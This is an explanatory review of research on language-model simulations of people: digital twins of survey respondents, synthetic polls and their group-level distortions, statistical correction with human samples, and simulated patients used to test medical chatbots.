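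|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 40% | 33% | 40% |

If both groups start at 60% cooperation, both drop quickly and settle at one third, much like the curves in the experiment. Players in group 1 tend to repeat their last choice, while players in group 2 tend to switch. If group 1 were the people and group 2 the simulation, a researcher who compared only the averages would find an excellent match, but would then predict that the incentive would raise cooperation by 7 points when it would raise it by 17.

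## Digital twins of surveyed individuals

Developers give a digital twin a very detailed persona prompt, hoping it will match one particular person and not only the average of a group. Expectations rose after *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that its twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when asked again. In later tests on less familiar questions, models given a detailed persona were little more accurate than models given a few demographic facts.

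### The interviews with 1,052 Americans

Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script written by sociologists and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered the participant's life story, family and work, and their opinions on issues such as race and policing. To create a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript, 6,491 words on average, into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. They did not train the model further.

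The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, and the twins matched the original answers 68.85% of the time. Normalised accuracy is the second figure divided by the first:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

On 100 questions, a typical twin therefore gets about 69 right, not 85. A twin given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, or about 58 right answers, so the interview added about 11. Random guessing would get about 27 right. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites later normalised accuracies of 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.74 for those built from demographics, which would reduce the interview's gain to about 7.

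Normalised accuracy divides how often a twin matches a person's answers by how often the person gives the same answer twice. A twin can score above 1 because it can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose someone has no settled view on a question and says yes on 60% of occasions. Two of their answers will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a twin that always says yes will match them 60% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.15.

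The interviews helped less with behaviour. In five economic games, where participants made choices such as how to share real money, the interview twins' errors were not significantly smaller than the demographic twins'. Across five experiments, the twins showed effects in the same four as the participants and none in the fifth, but their effects were too large. In an experiment on whether power makes people less trusting, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among participants and 2.97 among their twins.

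### The 19 new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science Advances*, tested twins of surveyed people on mostly new questions. The people came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which had asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Answering took about two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 preregistered studies, having publicly committed to the outcomes and main performance measures in advance. 1,784 people took part, and the 164 outcomes included their willingness to share a news story or apply for a particular job.

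To simulate each participant, GPT-4.1 received all of the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, followed by the new questions. (A news release on Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* describes the twins as trained on this information, but the main ones were only prompted with it.) The researchers measured accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance between twin and person}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

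and also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. The correlation is high if the people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
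| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The correlation improved more clearly but was still weak. Without a persona, the correlation was above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

Random answers score as high as 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for close answers. If someone chooses 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a random answer is 1.7 points away on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.71. On a scale where random answers score 0 and perfect ones 100, the model would score about 32 when given either the full persona or the demographic facts, and 28 when given no information about the person.

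The twins were not very good at estimating averages either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from estimating the average from ten people.

### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model given their full personas might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. The result was similar in one of the studies, where the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

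Conversely, a model can be accurate without distinguishing between people, as the average-answer baseline of Ahn and colleagues showed. They also measured how much of the variation between people the twins explained in the new studies. With the most predictable setting of GPT-4.1, the share was 0.1% without a persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full persona. It fell below 0.04% when they matched each twin with a participant other than its own, so the twins' answers did reflect information about the individual, but very little.

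One reason is that people's differences depend heavily on the question. For example, knowing that someone likes jazz more than most people do doesn't help predict whether they like coriander. In Twin-2K-500, such question-specific differences made up 55 of the 61 percentage points of variation that were stable over time. The twins recovered about a tenth of these differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The twins explained 13.4 points of variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 on 29 other questions. A persona seems to help mainly when it contains something related to the question.

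Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personas and other participants' answers to each new question, to find out whether the personas lacked information or the language model failed to use it. Even with answers from 650 people, the statistical model's correlation stayed below 0.29, so the personas probably contained limited information about these outcomes. But the language model didn't use all of that information. In a similar comparison by Ahn and colleagues, a simple regression explained 9.0% of the variation, about twice as much as the twins did.

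Twins can predict people's answers to a new question before anyone has answered it. The statistical model needed about 180 people's answers to the new question to match the twins' correlation. Even a weak ranking might help a company see which of its customers are more likely to be interested in a product, as long as it doesn't treat a twin's answer as the customer's own.

### The five distortions

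Peng and colleagues also describe five ways in which the twins differed from people. This analysis was exploratory, as they had not committed in advance to testing for these distortions.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins with full personas answered more like demographic twins than like the real people |
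| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew facts that people didn't and avoided some common errors of judgment |

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins given full personas differed by 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics, and by 0.252 from people's own answers. But people's answers include random variation, so even an ideal twin's answers could be closer to a demographic twin's than to the person's. Twins' answers also correlated more strongly with people's when the twins had full personas, which shows that they used more than demographics.

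The twins were also rational in some experiments but not in others. In a new experiment, people were more likely to choose a green energy plan if it was the default, but their twins were not. In a well-known experiment on organ donation, the default strongly affected the twins' choices but had no effect on the people's. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result from its training data.

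Another study tested whether thinking about accuracy makes people more selective about the news they share. Earlier research had found that it does for political news. Among 1,003 people who saw entertainment headlines, thinking about accuracy made no significant difference to how well they distinguished true stories from false ones. Their twins became clearly more selective, as the earlier research would predict, so a test on the twins alone would have suggested that the method also works for entertainment news.

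### Centaur and other models as twins

Peng and colleagues repeated the studies with several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. They also tested Centaur and the Llama model it was built from, giving each either no persona or a 13,000-character summary of the person's answers. Centaur was more accurate than Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. The summary raised the correlation for both models.

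The test put Centaur at a disadvantage. Centaur had been trained to predict one choice at a time without a persona, but here it had to answer whole questionnaires in a fixed format. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model trained on both choices and personas would do.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers made the twins' answers more varied but less accurate about individuals. Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of answers in the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the share of question-specific variation that the twins explained fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Socrates. It also made GPT-4.1 worse at predicting average answers.

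### Learning about groups or recognising individuals

Even when demographic details improve a trained model's predictions, the model may not have learned anything about demographic groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how particular people would rate texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. Their data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They gave the model each text alone, with the rater's age, gender, race and education, with an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or with both the demographic details and the number.

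When the model predicted how people it had seen in training would rate new texts, the demographic details helped, but the identifying number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For people the model had not seen in training, neither made a noticeable difference. The number could not have helped, because it was new to the model, but the demographic details should have helped if the model had learned how, say, age affects what people find offensive.

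Orlikowski and colleagues argue that this happens because a combination of demographic details can identify an individual rater. If the training data includes only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her habits and apply them whenever it sees that combination. The results support this explanation, since demographic details helped most with raters whose combination was unique and gave no consistent benefit for raters with common combinations.

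A digital twin is meant to imitate someone already known, so it is fine for it to recognise individuals. The models that received identifying numbers also came closer to the real distribution of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. Recognising individuals becomes a problem when a developer trains a model on some people and uses it to simulate others from their demographics. Such a model can do well in a test that includes the people it was trained on, even if it has learned nothing useful for simulating anyone else.

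The study covered only four demographic facts and only US raters, and demographics may matter more for other questions. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, demographic facts did raise the correlation, from 0.080 to 0.145, but GPT-4.1 had not been trained on those people's answers.

### Why the results differ, and the reply from twin builders

Park and colleagues responded to the criticism in a revised version of their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. They confirmed part of the criticism, finding that twins given only demographics agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person on 75% of answers, and with the actual person on 61%. Twins given both the interview and survey answers agreed with the uninformed simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. People gave the same answer 80%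 of the time when asked again. The additional information also reduced seven of eight measured distortions, typically by about half.

This is good evidence that a detailed persona can add a lot, and it is compatible with the results of Peng and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. The General Social Survey asks about subjects such as work, religion and politics, which people discuss when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but participants had still directly answered about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews and had given some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects such as digital certificates for luxury goods, to which a personality questionnaire is less relevant.

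The measures differed too. Park and colleagues calculated their personality correlation across the traits within each person, not across people for each trait. A twin can do well on this measure by giving higher scores to the traits that tend to be high in everyone. In the revised paper, the demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73, although their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

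The form of the persona seems to matter less than the first version of the paper suggested. In that version, twins built from survey answers and economic games scored 0.76 on the General Social Survey, while twins built from interviews scored 0.85. In the revision, survey answers alone worked as well as interviews, and combining the two added about three percentage points. The amount of text also matters little. Removing 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the summary that Peng and colleagues tested did about as well as the full set of answers, which was ten times as long. However, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a summary did worse than the full answers in the original tests by Toubia and colleagues.

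The two teams agree most closely about behaviour. Even in the revised paper, twins with detailed personas predicted choices in the economic games no better than simply predicting the average choice for everyone. The twins' error was 0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the average choice and 0.21 for people repeating the games.

Joon Sung Park, the paper's lead author, now runs Simile, which sells simulations of this kind. Two of the other researchers are also founders. In an interview for Latent Space's *Simulation*, Park argued that prompting is not enough, because text from the web records what people say more than what they do, so Simile also collects data on real purchases and randomised experiments to train its models. The paper's 85% figure refers only to survey answers, although the episode's description applies it to both attitudes and behaviour.

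Park's explanation fits the results of the games, but the one training experiment in the revised paper does not yet support the proposed solution. Fine-tuning an open model on participants' own answers and choices lowered its error in the games to 0.24, but the model achieved this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

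## Pew's synthetic survey and the misrepresentation of groups

A pollster may not mind if digital twins get individuals wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested whether twins can reproduce the results of high-quality polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) had AI models answer survey questions as members of Pew's panel, using profile information about each person. Some questions covered topical issues and others tested factual knowledge. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

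Synthetic surveys can be fairly accurate overall and still make large errors about groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real totals on frequently asked political questions. The average error within subgroups was 10 points and could reach 30 points in the smallest ones. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in such results, but they agree with Pew's.

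Simulations also do better on questions that pollsters ask often. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. One likely reason is that the model's training data contained many published polls on the familiar questions. If so, a company that tests a simulator on presidential approval will learn little about how well it predicts opinions on a new product or a local planning dispute.

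Surveys of people have errors too, so a simulation that differs from one isn't necessarily wrong. Election results provide an independent check on both. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties across 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. Fourteen races are too few to measure the difference precisely, and a polling average combines several surveys, so a single human poll might have done worse.

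### Asking for one answer or for percentages

Much of the error depends on how researchers question the model. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an experiment by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce the results with simulated respondents. Giving the model 996 demographic personas and collecting one answer from each roughly tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model what percentage of people would give each answer.

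The simulated respondents tended to give their group's stereotypical answer. Adding transcripts of interviews with the real participants halved the loss of variety, but still gave worse results than the single question about percentages. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of one answer reduced the error by 35–48%. If that reduction applies to the tripled error, the error would still be one and a half to two times that of the simplest method.

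The researchers also tried post-stratification, which estimates the opinion of each demographic group separately and then weights the groups by their share of the population. Pollsters use it when a sample contains, say, too many graduates. It did not remove the remaining error, perhaps because weighting can correct the proportion of young women in a sample but can't correct wrong answers from the simulated young women.

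According to Andrew Gordon, the study's first author, the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one. Suppose 55% of people prefer one design and every simulated respondent chooses it. The simulation correctly identifies the more popular design but overstates its support by 45 percentage points. That might be good enough for a company that only needs to choose which of two designs to sell, but it would badly mislead a company deciding whether to offer both.

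*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar contrast in two kinds of survey. Models reproduced the spread of answers in a group reasonably well, especially when asked for percentages. But they never predicted individuals better than simple baselines did, and usually did worse. The baselines included the overall distribution of answers and a regression on demographics.

A researcher who wants percentages from a model can have it write them out, or can read the probabilities it gives to each answer option as its next word. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the two methods and finds that they can differ even on which answer is most common in the same group. It also cites earlier work in which personas and examples brought models' answers closer to those of a group but did not make them match fully.

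### How a simulator can exaggerate some differences and erase others

The same method can exaggerate some group differences and flatten others. The majority simulator from the example of groups A and B gives everybody their group's most common answer, so it exaggerates the difference between the groups when their majorities disagree and flattens it when they agree.

| | Real yes in A and B | Real gap | Simulated yes in A and B | Simulated gap |
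|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities disagree | 80% and 40% | 40 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| Majorities agree | 80% and 60% | 20 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

In the second row, the simulation also has everyone giving an answer that three people in ten would reject. In both rows, the error is largest for the most divided group. The simulator is off by 20 points in a group where 80% say yes, and by 40 points where 60% or 40% do. A large error for a group may therefore arise because the model understates disagreement among its members, even if it is right about what most of them think. It is unclear how much this explains Pew's errors for Republicans and Black adults.

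Exaggeration can make group-specific answers worse than no group information at all. Suppose a simulator gets the overall average right but multiplies every group's distance from it by $k$:

$$\text{simulated}_g = \text{average} + k\,(\text{real}_g - \text{average})$$

The error for a group is then $|k-1|$ times its real distance from the average. A rule that gives every group the average has an error equal to that distance. The simulator is therefore better only when $k$ is between 0 and 2, so it can shrink the real differences or stretch them to less than double their size. In the first row of the table, the gap grows to two and a half times its real size. The majority simulator's average error for the two groups is 30 points, while giving both groups the true average of 60% would be off by 20 points.

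In practice, the average comes from a survey of people, and anyone with that survey may be able to look up the groups directly. But a researcher with a small survey might trust its average and use a simulation to estimate groups with too few respondents. The fair test is then whether the simulation estimates those groups more accurately than the survey's average does.

Models can also hide differences in groups' views by giving cautious answers. *AI-generated survey data*, a review of the research, describes a 2024 experiment by Sun and others in which 99.96% of simulated Democrats and 99.22% of simulated Republicans voted for their own party's candidate, far higher shares than among real respondents. Yet on sensitive subjects such as race, religion and sexuality, the model tended to give "harmless" answers whatever the persona, especially for Black people and Democrats. Assistant tuning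 is a likely cause, because developers use it to discourage offensive statements, including some that real respondents would agree with.

Party differences can shrink too. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, simulated party groups moved towards an even split. A model that has little information about how a party's supporters see an issue may predict a more even split, particularly if the issue is new. We therefore can't correct simulated polls in general by shrinking or stretching all the group differences.

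Even simulators with accurate averages can produce answers that vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a much older model, play people with various demographic and political characteristics and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated answers varied less. An average of 50 on a 100-point scale could come from people who are all indifferent or from two hostile camps, and these call for very different political decisions.

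A simulator's answers about different groups may be inconsistent with one another. In a real survey, the percentage of women who say yes always lies between the percentages for younger and older women, since every woman belongs to one of those groups. But a model asked about each group separately might give 70% for women, 50% for younger women and 60% for older women. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found this kind of structural inconsistency when comparing models with a large US election survey from 2020. So a model can look accurate when a population is described one way and inaccurate when the same population is divided into smaller groups.

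### Groups as outsiders see them

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; final version 2025) argues that a model may learn how outsiders imagine a group instead of what its members think. People seldom state their identity when they write about everyday things. If a blind person's restaurant review doesn't mention blindness, a model can't connect it with blind people. Text that does mention blindness is more likely to be about blindness, and sighted people wrote some of it. When a persona prompt contains the word "blind", the model imitates that text.

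To test this, they compared models' answers with those of people describing their own group and of outsiders imitating its members. One set of multiple-choice questions was about how difficult life is for various groups. For groups defined by race, or by race and gender together, outsiders tended to overstate the difficulty compared with members, and the models overstated it even more.

This is direct evidence that the models misportray people, and it shows that sympathetic answers can be inaccurate too. A simulated respondent who talks constantly about hardship may sound respectful while leaving out most of what a real person would want to discuss. But the test can only distinguish insiders' views from outsiders' where the two differ, and on some questions they hardly do. The models tested are also several generations old.

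Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also compared the variety of 100 responses for each group, using four measures. The models' responses were less varied than people's for every group and every type of question. The researchers attribute this partly to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to common text. That explanation seems incomplete, because this objective alone tends to produce the sampling simulator, which keeps minority answers. Assistant tuning and settings that favour the most probable words are more likely to remove them. This suggests that better training could restore some of the variety. Restoring it would not solve misportrayal, since a model can reproduce the full variety of outsiders' opinions about a group without learning what its members think.

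Flattening particularly affects people who disagree with most of their group. If 15% of a religious minority oppose an exemption its leaders have requested, a simulator may show no opposition. Flattening also hides dissenters in the rest of the population, but a real survey usually includes plenty of them. For a small group, the simulation may be the only evidence a decision-maker sees.

### When a model also invents the people

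Some persona prompts describe invented people. A census counts the people of each age, sex and race in an area but does not record their hobbies, values or life stories, and privacy rules limit access to detailed records. Developers therefore often have a language model invent these details. In *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such personas in forecasts of US presidential elections and in general opinion surveys. They found systematic biases that could move the results far from the real ones.

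Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 older men in a rural district would vote Republican and 30 would vote Democratic. A model writes a life story for each man, but it tends to produce warm, public-spirited descriptions, so it turns 20 of the 70 Republicans into keen environmental volunteers of a kind who would usually vote Democratic. A second model, given these stories, predicts an even split. That prediction may be reasonable for the people described, but the descriptions don't match the men who live in the district. A demographic check would not detect the error, because the ages, sexes and locations still match the census.

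In this example, a better simulator would not help, because it would only predict more accurately how the wrong people would vote. Li and colleagues call for a systematic science of persona generation and have released about a million generated personas for others to study. Developers could reduce the problem by taking beliefs and habits from real survey records, as Pew did with its panel profiles, but Pew's results show that real profiles do not guarantee accurate answers.

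More careful generation can make simulated surveys more repeatable without making them much more accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues about plant-based alternatives to meat. They surveyed people in three weekly waves and created 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen. The table shows the average rate at which repeated samples passed their consistency tests.

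| Source of the answers | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Many respondents generated from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then expanded | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The two-stage method was almost as consistent as surveying people again, but average alignment with human answers stayed below 0.50 for nearly all of the synthetic samples. The more sophisticated methods improved alignment much less than they improved consistency. A company that repeats a simulation of shoppers may therefore get the same wrong result each time, such as an overestimate of how much people like soya burgers.

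Simulating more people doesn't solve this either. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random variation, but not a mistake that all the respondents share.

### Who is harmed

These errors do the most damage when a simulation replaces people's chance to speak for themselves. US government agencies must let anyone comment on proposed regulations and must respond to significant comments. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could stand in for the groups that comment. No single group of real commenters raised every concern, so an agency had to hear from a mixture of groups to learn about them all. Telling a model which group to speak for barely changed the concerns it raised. The models also spread their comments almost evenly across a proposal's provisions, whereas people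 concentrated on a few.

The models agreed most with government bodies and industry, which write in the same formal language as the models. This could harm people whose concerns are practical and specific. For example, if a small fishing business would object to a single reporting deadline, a simulated comment about every section of the rule might bury that objection or omit it, and the agency wouldn't have to answer the objection if nobody raised it.

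*DOCKET* acknowledges that its personas may have had an unusually weak effect because the formal style of these comments is restrictive. Pew's exaggerated group differences show that personas affect survey answers more strongly. A remedy for stereotyping in a survey, such as giving the model less information about group membership, could therefore make groups sound even more similar in a consultation where they already sound alike.

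Simulated opinions can also mislead the public. *AI polls are fake polls* describes an Axios news report that "a majority of people" trust their own doctors and nurses. The report did not mention that the finding came from Aaru, a company that simulates respondents. The claim may well be true, but readers couldn't tell that it was a prediction. People who disagree with a simulated majority can't point out that nobody asked them, and politicians may respond to an opinion that few voters hold.

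Harvard's Ash Center argues that simulation can generate more data about populations too small to survey reliably and lets researchers ask follow-up questions immediately. These are real advantages, and a simulation might also help a campaign think of questions to ask. But in Verasight's first test, the smallest groups had the largest errors, and such errors are hard to find because there is little human data to check them against.

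*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* warns that products designed for simulated customers may suit only a stereotyped average user. Suppose 15% of a bank's older customers would leave if it closed its telephone line. If a simulator gives every older customer the majority's answer, the bank will see no risk in closing the line. If it then does so, it will lose those customers after withdrawing a service they need.

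### Correcting the total with a human sample

Some researchers combine a large simulation with a smaller survey of real people, as Hullman and colleagues describe. The basic correction takes the simulated average for the whole population and adds the average difference between human and simulated answers in the survey:

$$\hat\theta = \bar F_{\text{all}} + (\bar Y - \bar F_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar F_{\text{all}}$ is the simulated average for the population, $\bar Y$ is the average human answer in the sample, and $\bar F_{\text{sample}}$ is the average answer of the sampled people's simulated counterparts. Suppose the simulation predicts that 70% of the population would say yes. Of 500 people surveyed, 60% say yes, while 68% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulation is eight percentage points too high for this sample, so we subtract eight points from 70% to get a corrected estimate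 of 62%.

The simulated counterparts of the 500 people surveyed say yes slightly less often than the simulated population (68% against 70%). This suggests that the survey happened to include slightly too few people who would say yes, so the correction adds the two-point difference to the survey's 60%, giving an estimate of 62%. If the 500 people are a random sample, the method is right on average, however biased the simulator is.

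Being right on average does not make it precise. If the simulator is poor at distinguishing people who say yes from people who say no, the two-point difference is mostly noise, and adding all of it makes the estimate less reliable. A better version adds only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar F_{\text{all}} - \bar F_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the survey alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the basic correction. If there are so many simulated answers that $\bar F_{\text{all}}$ has no random error, the variance of the estimate is

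$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people surveyed, $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of human and simulated answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and their counterparts'. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, and it then equals

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

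Surveying $n$ people with the simulation is therefore as good as surveying $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people without it. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 for the digital twins in the 19 new studies. At that correlation, adding the simulation is as good as surveying only about 4% more people, because $1/(1-0.2^2) \approx 1.04$. The table applies this correlation to the example.

| Method | Estimate | Typical random error | Equivalent number of people |
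|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, no simulation | 60.0% | 2.19 points | 500 |
| Basic correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 62.0% | 2.71 points | 328 |
| Best weight ($\lambda = 0.21$) | 60.4% | 2.15 points | 521 |

The basic correction loses the equivalent of more than 170 people's answers. It would improve on the survey alone only if the correlation were above about 0.48. The best weight adds the equivalent of 21 people's answers, but this is optimistic because a researcher has to estimate the weight from the same 500 answers.

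To use such twins in this way, a pollster would also need hundreds of earlier answers from many people outside the new survey. When twins were built from demographic facts alone, the correlation in those studies was 0.145, which gives a gain of about 2%. Pollsters already weight their samples by demographics, so they would already have some of that gain.

Simulation becomes much more useful as the correlation rises. A correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to adding a third more respondents, and 0.71 doubles the effective sample. In the study where twins with detailed personas reached 0.555, the gain would have been about 45%. The method is therefore promising for questions closely related to something the model has been told about each person, and researchers can use the survey data to check whether the correlation is high enough.

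The correction also depends on the human answers coming from real people. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone who runs five AI bots, each completing 200 online surveys a day for a dollar apiece, and earns $30,000 a month. If such bots are among the 500 respondents, their answers may agree closely with the simulation and make it look more accurate than it is. Pew's own panel is less vulnerable because Pew chooses its members at random. It also invites them to fewer than two surveys a month and pays about $11 for each, so a cheater could earn only about $22 a month.

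### Groups that the sample leaves out

Correcting the total can still leave the estimate for every group wrong. Suppose 450 of the 500 people belong to a large group for which the simulator is 10 points too high, and the other 50 belong to a small group for which it is 10 points too low. On average it is eight points too high, as in the example. Subtracting eight points from both groups' estimates corrects the total, but leaves the large group's estimate two points too high and the small group's 18 points too low.

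| | Large group | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before correction | +10 | −10 | +8 |
| Error after correction | +2 | −18 | 0 |

The correction nearly doubles the error for the small group. A researcher could correct each group separately, but with 50 people the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and a correlation of 0.2 hardly reduces it. To make that margin much smaller, the researcher would have to survey more members of the group. If the sample contains no members of the group, the researcher has no human answers to compare with the simulated ones and has to assume that the simulator makes the same errors about the group as it does about other people.

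## Simulated patients

Medical schools have long hired actors, known as standardised patients, to play ill people so that students can practise. Language models now play patients for trainee doctors and counsellors. *PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for patient simulation, also describes using simulated patients to test chatbots that give advice or emotional support.

A trainee needs a patient who reacts sensibly to good and bad questions, and needs to meet different kinds of patients over time. The mix of illnesses doesn't have to be realistic, since a teacher may want extra practice on rare ones. When simulated patients are used to test a chatbot, the result is usually a rate, so it depends on how often the patients do things like forget a symptom. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls the patient simulator part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine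 what evidence the interviewer gets. If half of real patients leave out an important symptom and simulated ones never do, the test will make the chatbot look better than it is.

### People and simulated users with the same chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right choice in each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

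The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

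People without a chatbot chose the right service about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. A developer who had tested only with simulated users would have expected much better results from chatbot users.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they saw the whole scenario, but 66–73% of the time in conversations with people. People then left it out of about half of their final answers.

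The first loss is partly due to missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary facts. In nine of those, the participant never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

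The second loss was larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. A simulated user that withholds symptoms realistically but then accepts the best suggestion would still succeed more often than people do. Bean and colleagues did not report where the simulated users' conversations failed, so we can't tell how much each loss contributed to the gap between simulated users and people.

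Simulated users could still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as people. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line that predicted people's success in a scenario from the simulated users' success. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated users was also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choosing a service, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

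The slopes for choosing a service are weaker evidence against the simulation than they appear. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose correctly or none did. Such extreme results can produce a low slope even when the simulation separates hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly. For example, if people succeeded in 30% of attempts at hard scenarios and 63% at easy ones, while simulated users succeeded in 0% and 100%, the slope would be 0.33. But for naming conditions, the simulation gave no indication of which scenarios people would find difficult. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, all these slopes are imprecise.

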